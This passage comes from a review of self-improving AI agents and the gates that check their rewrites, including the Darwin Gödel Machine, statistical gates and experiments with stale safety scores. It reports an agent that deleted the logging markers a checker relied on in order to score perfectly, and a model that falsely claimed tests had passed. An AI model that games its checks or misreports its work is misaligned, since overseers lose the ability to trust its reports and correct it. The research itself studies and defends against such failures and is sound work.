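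The *gain* is better supported, because the first and last agents used the same language model and faced the same faulty tests. The agent developed on SWE-bench also doubled the first agent's score on Polyglot, which was not used in its development. The agent developed on Polyglot beat the first agent's SWE-bench score by much less, 4.5 percentage points. It scored 38% on the 50 Polyglot tasks used to choose agents but 30.7% on the full set, which suggests that some of its apparent gain on those 50 tasks came from the selection.

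Even a perfect coding benchmark would be a proxy. Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that is better at coding tasks will also be better at improving itself, since both involve editing code. They warn that if a benchmark leaves out a desirable property, such as safety, self-modification could make agents worse in that respect with each generation.

Omohundro's argument for goal preservation doesn't apply here, because an outer program compares the agents using only their scores. If an agent lost a property that the benchmark doesn't measure, the outer program wouldn't rank it below its parent for that loss.

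### The missing markers

Zhang and colleagues also tried using the system to correct a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the language model inside the agents. After a very long exchange, the model sometimes wrote out a command and its result as ordinary text without running anything. In one case, it reported that six tests had passed when it had not run any.

To detect this, the agent's program put special markers in its log whenever it actually used a tool. When the model invented a tool call, it tended to imitate the markers too, so a checking function looked for them in the model's own text. An agent could get up to 1 point on a task for avoiding invented calls. If it invented none, it could get up to 2 points by using real tools whenever it called the model. The final score was the average over three tasks.

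After 150 rounds, Agent 96 had scored 1.67 out of 2. Its ancestors had improved the records of tool use and then tried several remedies, such as deleting invented calls from the text. Agent 114 got a perfect score after only two changes, but it did so by removing the code that logged the markers, although the instructions said not to change them. The model could still invent tool calls, but the checking function no longer had any markers to find.

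The researchers wanted to stop the model from inventing tool calls, and they used the score as a proxy for that goal. Agent 114 changed neither the goal nor how the score was calculated. The checking function was outside the agents' code and hidden from them while they modified themselves, but it relied on markers produced by code they could edit. An agent could therefore change the measurement without touching the function that calculated the score. The heating controller would be doing something similar if it disconnected the thermometer that records cold bedrooms.

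The agent's new code recorded tool use in a different format, which a programmer might do to tidy up the log, so the change doesn't show that the agent meant to deceive anyone. Selection by score would favour the change whatever the reason for it.

Zhang and colleagues call this "objective hacking", meaning that a system optimizes the measurable objective without solving the problem behind it. They connect it with Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They found that objective hacking was more frequent when the agents could see the checking functions, but agent 114 did it even though the functions were hidden.

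A gate that compared only scores would have ranked agent 114 above agent 96. The researchers discovered the problem by examining what the agent had changed. As with the delusion box, requiring a proof would not have helped unless the utility function referred to the actual tool calls.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that future systems might include an unmodifiable part that can evaluate the rest and stop it. This is close to Lenat's solution, but their case study shows that such a part would need evidence the agents cannot alter. For example, the outer program could run every tool itself, keep its own list of the calls, and check the model's claims against that list. An agent then could not improve its score by deleting its own records.

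### Successors and the improvement procedure

The Darwin Gödel Machine is less self-referential than its name suggests. Its agents can rewrite their tools, instructions and ways of working, but not the archive or the rule for choosing parents. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) points out that the machine also uses a fixed procedure to decide what an agent should improve next, and says that most systems derived from the machine have similar fixed parts.

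One of these successors, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, changes how the system guides its search. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), it uses a measure based on clades. In biology, a clade is an ancestor and all its descendants. Suppose agent A scores 40% but its descendants average 30%, while agent B scores 35% and its descendants average 45%. A search based on the descendants' scores would favour B.

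This resembles the target theorem, which also counts everything that a rewrite leads to. But the Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates the value of future changes from the scores of agents it has already tested, so it can be wrong about descendants that don't exist yet. The new measure helps the search find productive lines of agents, but it doesn't give the agents control over the search.

Other systems let the agent edit more of the improvement procedure. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) names two examples, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents. Gödel Agent replaces parts of its own program while running. A hyperagent is a single editable program that contains a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which changes both agents.

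Zhang and colleagues developed hyperagents because getting better at a task doesn't always make an agent better at modifying itself. An agent that improves at writing poetry, for instance, may be no better at editing its own code. With an editable meta agent, the system can improve the two skills separately.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with DGM-Hyperagents, an extension of the Darwin Gödel Machine. Its gains on Polyglot were comparable to the original system's, and it did better at reviewing research papers and designing rewards for robots. It added a lasting memory and a record of its performance to its improvement procedure. Meta agents developed on paper review and robotics were also good at producing agents that grade mathematics solutions, a task they had not worked on. The researchers do not claim that the system will improve ever faster, and their experiments were too limited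 to show this.

The Darwin Gödel Machine could not edit its language model or the tests. In the main experiments, it also could not change how parents were chosen, although some preliminary experiments allowed this.

*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (Zhou, 2026) describes an agent whose design limits what it can change. At the lowest of three levels, a language model uses a program to play text-based games. At the middle level it rewrites that program, and at the highest it rewrites the strategy for making those changes. The agent cannot change the code that runs the highest level, and it does not control the scores or how tasks are split between development and testing.

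| System | What it can change | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel machine | Nearly all its software, after a proof | Parts that the hardware reserves |
| Eurisko, after H59 | Concepts, heuristics and other code | A small body of protected code |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agents' tools, instructions and ways of working | The language model, the procedure for proposing changes, the archive, the choice of parents and the tests |
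| DGM-Hyperagents | The agents and their procedure for making changes | The language model, the tests and, in the main experiments, the choice of parents |
| Hierarchical Self-Improvement | The game-playing program and the strategy for rewriting it | The language model, the code that runs the highest level and the tests |

Zhou's results also show how much such a system depends on its fixed parts. Rewriting the program raised the average score by 39.3 percentage points on one set of moderately difficult games, but brought no improvement on NetHack, which was too hard for the language model. The model made so little progress on NetHack that the system could not use the scores to select helpful changes.

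## Statistical tests, stored scores and losses over many rewrites

Part of any change in score between versions is luck, so a system that keeps testing new versions will eventually find one that does well by chance. Suppose a heating controller tests 20 rewrites that make no difference, and each has a 5% chance of passing anyway. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The controller then builds its next rewrites on a rewrite that passed, so it may never discover the mistake.

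### An error budget for all future rewrites

In *SGM*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) propose a gate that limits this risk over a system's whole life. Their Statistical Gödel Machine still requires a justification for every rewrite, but accepts a statistical test instead of a proof.

The machine separates proposing a change from confirming it. A proposer can generate changes by any method and screen them in a few trials that use little compute. If a change looks promising, the machine freezes it and compares the old and new programs in fresh trials, with the same random starting conditions for both. The trials must be fresh because a change that ranked first among many probably had some luck in the screening trials.

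One of Wu and colleagues' experiments shows that the short trials can mislead. On ImageNet-100, an image-recognition benchmark, a change in how the training blends images together seemed to raise accuracy by 2.9 percentage points in four pairs of short training runs. In 12 pairs of longer runs, it lowered accuracy from 76.65% to 72.62%, so the gate rejected it.

The simplest version of the test calculates a lower bound on the true improvement:

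L = m − (b − a) × √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

Here m is the average difference between the new program and the old one over n pairs of trials, a and b are the smallest and largest possible differences, and δ is the chance of error the designers allow. The gate accepts the change only if L is above zero. For example, if differences can range from −1 to 1 and δ is 2.5%, the average gain over 400 pairs must exceed 0.136.

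The designers limit the risk over all future changes by dividing a total error budget among the confirmations. With a budget of 5%, they could allow a 2.5% chance of error in the first confirmation, 1.25% in the second, 0.625% in the third, and so on. The chance of at least one error can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, whether or not the errors are independent, and this sum stays below 5% however many confirmations there are. So the chance that the system ever accepts a change that makes it worse is at most 5%. A change that fails the preliminary trials uses none of the budget.

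Another test works like betting. The gate starts with a stake of 1 and bets a fifth of its current stake on the new program in every comparison, so a win multiplies the stake by 1.2 and a loss multiplies it by 0.8. If the new program is no better than the old one, the stake doesn't grow on average, and its chance of ever reaching 40 is at most 1 in 40, or 2.5%. The gate can therefore check the stake during the trials and accept the program as soon as the stake reaches 40, which could happen after as few as 21 comparisons if the new program wins them all.

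The table compares the halving schedule with the one in a later revision of Wu and colleagues' paper, which allows an error of 5%/(k(k + 1)) in confirmation k.

| Confirmation | Error allowed by halving | Stake needed | Error allowed by Wu and colleagues' schedule | Stake needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 40 | 2.5% | 40 |
| 2 | 1.25% | 80 | 0.83% | 120 |
| 3 | 0.625% | 160 | 0.42% | 240 |
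| 10 | 0.005% | 20,480 | 0.045% | 2,200 |
| All, without end | 5% | | 5% | |

Both schedules require stronger evidence over time, but the requirement grows much faster under halving. By the simple formula, the tenth confirmation needs about 2.7 times as many trials as the first under halving, and about 2.1 times as many under the other schedule. For the hundredth confirmation, the multiples are about 20 and 3.3.

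### How well the gate works

The first version of the paper reported certified improvements that the revised version no longer counts. In one, training with smaller batches raised accuracy on CIFAR-10, another image benchmark, by 2.35 points over 25 pairs of runs. The first version gave a lower bound of +0.03 for this gain, and the revised version gives −79.66.

The bound is so low because the difference between two accuracies can be anything from −100 to 100 points, and a test that allows for this needs a lot of data. By the simple formula, certifying a gain of 2.35 points with a 10% chance of error would take about 8,300 pairs of runs. The same formula would subtract about 39 points from the first version's main result, a gain of 5.51 points on CIFAR-100 over 30 pairs. Designers can assume a narrower range, but then the guarantee holds only if the differences stay within that range.

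As written in the first version, the betting test also carried its stake over from one proposal to the next, so a strong proposal's wins could have helped a weak one pass. The revised version resets the stake to 1 for each confirmation.

The revised version relies more on simulations, where the researchers know the true effect of every change. In one, a program estimates the area under a curve, and each proposed change alters how finely it divides the curve. At one accuracy setting, 76.5% of runs accepted at least one harmful change when the system adopted changes after the initial trials alone. When the system also had to confirm changes on fresh trials, no runs accepted a harmful change, whether the system shared one error budget across all tests or allowed a 5% chance of error for each test.

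A second simulation compares those two policies over 40 proposals, some helpful, some useless and some harmful. Out of 2,000 runs, 79 accepted at least one useless or harmful change when each test had its own 5% budget, and 3 did with a shared budget. One of the 79 accepted a harmful change, and the rest accepted only useless ones. In these simulations, most of the protection came from the fresh trials.

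The shared budget also made the gate miss more real improvements. When the best changes won 62.5% of comparisons, the gate accepted 5.0 improvements per run instead of 5.4 and used about 20% more trials. When the best changes won only 55%, it accepted 0.3 instead of 1.3. With a limit of 512 comparisons, a change that wins 55% of the time has a 24% chance of passing the first confirmation and a 5% chance of passing the tenth. A better test could raise these chances, but not above 62% and 15% under the same limits.

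Wu and colleagues prove that if each confirmation uses a limited number of win-or-lose comparisons, a gate of this kind will almost certainly accept only finitely many changes, even if it runs forever. The machine could therefore stop improving while good rewrites remain, as a Gödel machine can when it lacks a proof. Their bound on the number of accepted changes is far too large to help predict when this would happen. For 512 comparisons, it is 2⁵¹² × 0.05.

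The guarantee covers only the measure that the designers chose. If the heating controller's trials use only the hall thermometer, the gate can certify with high confidence a rewrite that closes the bedroom valves. Testing on a fixed benchmark limits the guarantee further. If the gate keeps drawing random questions from the same collection, the results estimate average performance on that collection, including any faulty questions, rather than performance on new questions.

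### When a better fit makes a worse learner

A self-modifying learner can also damage its own ability to learn from data. Suppose the heating controller uses the outdoor temperature to predict whether a night will need an early start. Under its first rule, the prediction can change only once as the temperature rises, from "early" to "late". Each time the rule fails to match its records, the controller rewrites itself to allow one more change. With records of ten nights at different temperatures, nine changes are enough to match any pattern, even one produced by coin tosses. The controller's perfect fit to its records is therefore no evidence that it will predict the next night correctly.

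Learning theorists measure this flexibility by the VC dimension, the largest number of cases for which a set of rules can produce every possible pattern of answers. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) ask when a learner can change itself without losing the guarantee that enough data will make it accurate. This guarantee means that for any desired accuracy and confidence, some finite number of examples is enough, whatever process generates them.

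Their Theorem 1 states that this guarantee survives if and only if there is a fixed limit on the VC dimension of the combined set of rules the learner could reach through its own changes. Limiting each version separately is not enough. A version with a single rule has a VC dimension of 0, but a learner that can move between infinitely many such versions may still be able to match any pattern.

The agents in this model change themselves only after proving that the change immediately raises their utility. The proof doesn't prevent the damage, because the utility may depend only on data the agent already has. A Gödel machine with the usual utility function must meet a stricter condition, since its target theorem concerns future rewards.

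A learner that loses the guarantee can still predict well. The loss means that there is some process it would fail to learn however many examples it had. Large neural networks, for example, often predict well even though they are flexible enough to memorize their training data. Wang and colleagues' proof that a learner will destroy its own guarantee applies only when its utility function explicitly rewards flexibility and there is always a more flexible version that fits the data at least as well. Without such a reward, the loss is possible but not inevitable.

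Some rewrites don't affect flexibility. A learner that switches to a faster way to search the same rules keeps its guarantee if it still finds the rule that fits best. But a rewrite that makes the learner simpler can do harm. For example, permanently restricting it to a fixed amount of memory may make a learnable problem unlearnable.

Wang and colleagues propose accepting a change only if it meets two requirements. The new version must stay within a family of rules that has a limited VC dimension and that the designers fixed in advance. It must also do better than the current version on separate validation data by a margin of 2ε + τ, where ε is the largest likely error in any measurement and τ is the smallest real improvement worth having.

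Suppose ε is 3 percentage points and τ is 2. The measured error rate then has to fall by at least 8 points. In the worst case, the old version's true error rate is 3 points lower than measured and the new version's is 3 points higher, so the true improvement is still at least 2 points. Since each change improves the true error rate by at least 2 points, a learner whose first version is wrong 30% of the time can make at most ten changes if the best rule in the family is wrong 10% of the time.

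The designers can use the same validation data for every change, because ε covers all the rules in the family at once. Covering them all requires a wider margin. Halving ε takes about four times as much validation data, and a more flexible family also needs more. The designers also have to choose the family and the margins before they see the validation data. The Statistical Gödel Machine instead uses up part of its budget on each confirmation.

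This gate has to be protected from the learner, because a machine that gains utility by becoming more flexible has a reason to weaken the limit on flexibility. Lenat protected part of Eurisko's code for the same reason. Wang and colleagues say that the gate must be unchangeable, be enforced by something outside the learner, or allow only changes to itself that preserve the limit. They don't claim to have solved the problem of how to protect the last safeguard.

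### Three accepted updates that halve the true score

Even a gate that measures without error can let a system lose its original goal. Moser and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that a perfect gate is impossible for programs that may run forever, but they show that one is possible for a score with a time limit. They then show that such a gate can accept a series of updates that each make the system worse.

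Their Theorem 3 limits the number of proposals, the time for generating each one, and the time for running it. The gate tries every proposal within these limits and returns the first one with a higher timed score than the current program. Any program it returns is therefore better by that score, and if every proposal arrives in time and at least one is better, the gate returns a better one.

With time limits, a candidate can no longer defeat the gate by running it first, as the candidate in the proof of Theorem 1 does. Suppose the gate considers 20 proposals and allows 1,000 steps for generating each one and 1,000 for running it. If it also allows 1,000 steps for running the present program, it may take 41,000 steps in total. A candidate that tries to run the whole gate first can't finish within its own 1,000 steps, so it gets a timed score of 0. The limits may vary from case to case, as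 long as the gate can calculate them beforehand.

In Proposition 2, however, Moser and colleagues construct a chain of programs in which each update raises the timed score but lowers the true one. The timed score counts only the tasks a program solves within the time limit, while the true score counts every task it eventually solves. With six tasks, the chain has three updates.

| Program | Solved in time | Solved too late | Not solved | Timed score | True score |
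|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| After update 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| After update 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After update 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

With each update, the AI becomes fast at one slow task and gives up on another. The gate registers the gain but not the loss, because it had already counted the abandoned task as a failure. Over the three updates, the timed score rises from 0 to 3 and the true score falls from 6 to 3.

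The loss in this example involves no deception and no program that refers to itself. More trials or a stricter error budget would not prevent it, because the timed score really rises with every update. The updates are improvements if the designers care only about answers within the time limit, but the loss matters if they set the limit just to save testing time.

Moser and colleagues suggest keeping the short limit for everyday use and occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer one. If the longer limit is enough for the slow tasks, the four programs score 6, 5, 4 and 3, and the decline is obvious. The system also has to keep its earlier versions so that it can undo any loss it finds. Losses on tasks that need more time than the longer limit still go undetected. Moser and colleagues leave open how fast the true score could fall if the proposer adapted to the schedule of evaluations.

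### Old scores after a change in the rules

A score that was accurate when the system recorded it can also become wrong as conditions change. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, keeps its past agents' scores in an archive. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the machine's builders, tested what happens when such scores go out of date.

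In the experiments, language models repeatedly edited small programs that had to check for permission before acting. The main tasks involved account access, writing files only inside an authorized folder, using approved tools, and asking a simulated user for consent. Each test was a sequence of requests mixed with other events, such as the withdrawal of a permission. The simulator recorded what each program did, so unauthorized actions were recorded even if the program's output omitted them. A program that refused every request could not pass, because it had to carry out the permitted ones.

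The editing models had to make the programs use fewer resources without weakening the permission rules. In one group of tasks, a full permission check used 12 units, while checking whether an access token had changed used only 1. An obvious way to save resources was to store the fact that a token was valid and repeat the full check only after the token changed. This was safe under the initial rules, and programs that did it passed every test.

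The rules then changed so that permission also depended on something outside the token, such as a grant from another user. If that user withdrew the grant, the token stayed the same, so a program that relied on its memory continued to act without permission. The first version of each program, which made the full check on every request, remained correct.

In one set of 72 runs, the change came after four generations of edits and made 22 of the 24 programs edited by GPT-5.6 Sol unsafe. Those edited by Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to fail by omitting permitted work instead, and those edited by Qwen3 Coder remained correct. When the system tested its current program and two new edits in every generation, it repaired the unsafe programs quickly.

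The failures lasted when the system used stored scores to choose programs from an archive. Zhang and colleagues tested this in another 48 runs, using parts of two existing systems, OpenEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine. The rules changed after eight rounds. In 22 of the runs, the system kept selecting an unsafe program through the hundredth and final round, although its archive contained a correct alternative.

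In one of these runs, the unsafe program came from round 3 and had a stored score of 0.108, but it would have scored 0 under the new rules. Correct programs from rounds 9 and 13 were already in the archive, but the system never chose them because the unsafe program's stored score was higher.

When Zhang and colleagues updated all the stored scores at round 20, the system switched to the program from round 13 before making any new edits. They continued all 48 runs to round 60, both with the old scores and with updated ones, and tried the selected programs on new combinations of events.

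| Selected programs at round 60, out of 48 | Old scores | Updated scores |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe on the original tests | 22 | 0 |
| Fully correct on the original tests | 7 | 48 |
| Unsafe on new combinations of events | 25 | 3 |
| Fully correct on new combinations of events | 6 | 43 |

The programs missing from this table took no unauthorized actions but made other mistakes, such as leaving out permitted work. One of the three programs that remained unsafe kept a separate permission for each request but a single shared record of its last check time. After checking request A, it wrongly treated its old permission for request B as fresh. No test in the original set mixed requests in this way, so updating the scores could not reveal the mistake.

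The effect of retesting also depends on which decision uses the new scores. In the 72 earlier runs, the system could retest the program it was about to edit, the one it was about to run, or both. Retesting only the program to be edited left 22 unsafe programs running at the end, the same number as no retesting. When the system retested the program to be run, none of the programs running at the end were unsafe on the original tests.

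### When every proposal fails

A system may keep running its current program even after testing it and finding it unsafe. Many systems keep the current program if no proposed replacement passes the test. This rule is sensible when the current program works, but it applies even when that program has failed too.

To isolate the effect of this rule, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same 42 failed programs, with two attempts to repair each. Both attempts failed in 6 cases for GPT and 8 for Sonnet. In all 14 cases, keeping the current program left an unsafe program running, while going back to the first version made the system safe immediately.

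Returning to the first version works only if that version is still correct. In 24 other runs, a new rule made every program in the archive fail, including the first. The safest response was to stop running any program until a repair passed. A repair passed after one generation in 23 of the runs and after two in the other.

Models can repair a failed program sooner by editing its correct first version. Three other models, Devstral 2, GLM 4.7 Flash and Qwen3 Coder, had produced the 42 failed programs, and each tried to repair its own over six generations. At the end, 14 of the 42 were still unsafe when the models edited the failed programs, compared with only 1 when they edited the correct first versions. Devstral repaired all its programs either way, and the gap was largest for Qwen. GPT and Sonnet repaired nearly all 42 from either starting point, so the advantage may be small for stronger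 models.

Programs could still become more efficient under these safeguards. In 288 runs under unchanged rules, programs that had to pass every test from the start finished with versions that needed 43% less computation than the first ones, and all 288 were fully correct. When the system used only half the tests for the first three generations, the reduction was 61%, but only 193 of the programs were fully correct. In the consent task, 60 of the 61 changes that first made a program unsafe also reduced the computation it needed, so selecting for efficiency favoured the edits that removed the safeguard.

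The savings leave out the computation used for testing. If each version handled only one batch of work before the next replaced it, testing would use more computation than the more efficient programs saved. With 100 batches per version, the total came to about 63% of the computation the first versions would have used.

### Lost safeguards and changed goals

The language models that made the edits stayed the same throughout these experiments and were instructed to preserve every permission rule. The results therefore measure how a program loses a safeguard its designers required, not a change in the editing model's goals. The loss is more like the heating controller's Fahrenheit mistake than the deliberate adoption of a new goal.

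*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) examined a wider range of changes. Zhang and colleagues describe it as evidence of risks when agents change their models, memories, tools or ways of working, including when they create and reuse unsafe tools. If the model changes, its behaviour may drift even when the surrounding code and rules stay the same. That is closer to a change of goal than a lost permission check is, though a change in behaviour does not establish that the goal has changed. It is also harder to tell what caused a failure when so many parts can change. Zhang and colleagues kept the editing model fixed, so they could trace a lasting failure to the rule that selected the program.

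They also looked for drift in a less artificial setting, where agents served simulated customers of an airline and a shop. Over six generations, language models tried to reduce the amount of text used by editing the agents' working notes and the parts of each conversation the agents kept. In conversations where the customer had withdrawn consent, the agents proposed an unauthorized change in 16 of 168 cases before the edits and in 14 of 168 afterwards. The agents were unreliable from the start, but there was no sign that self-improvement had made them worse.
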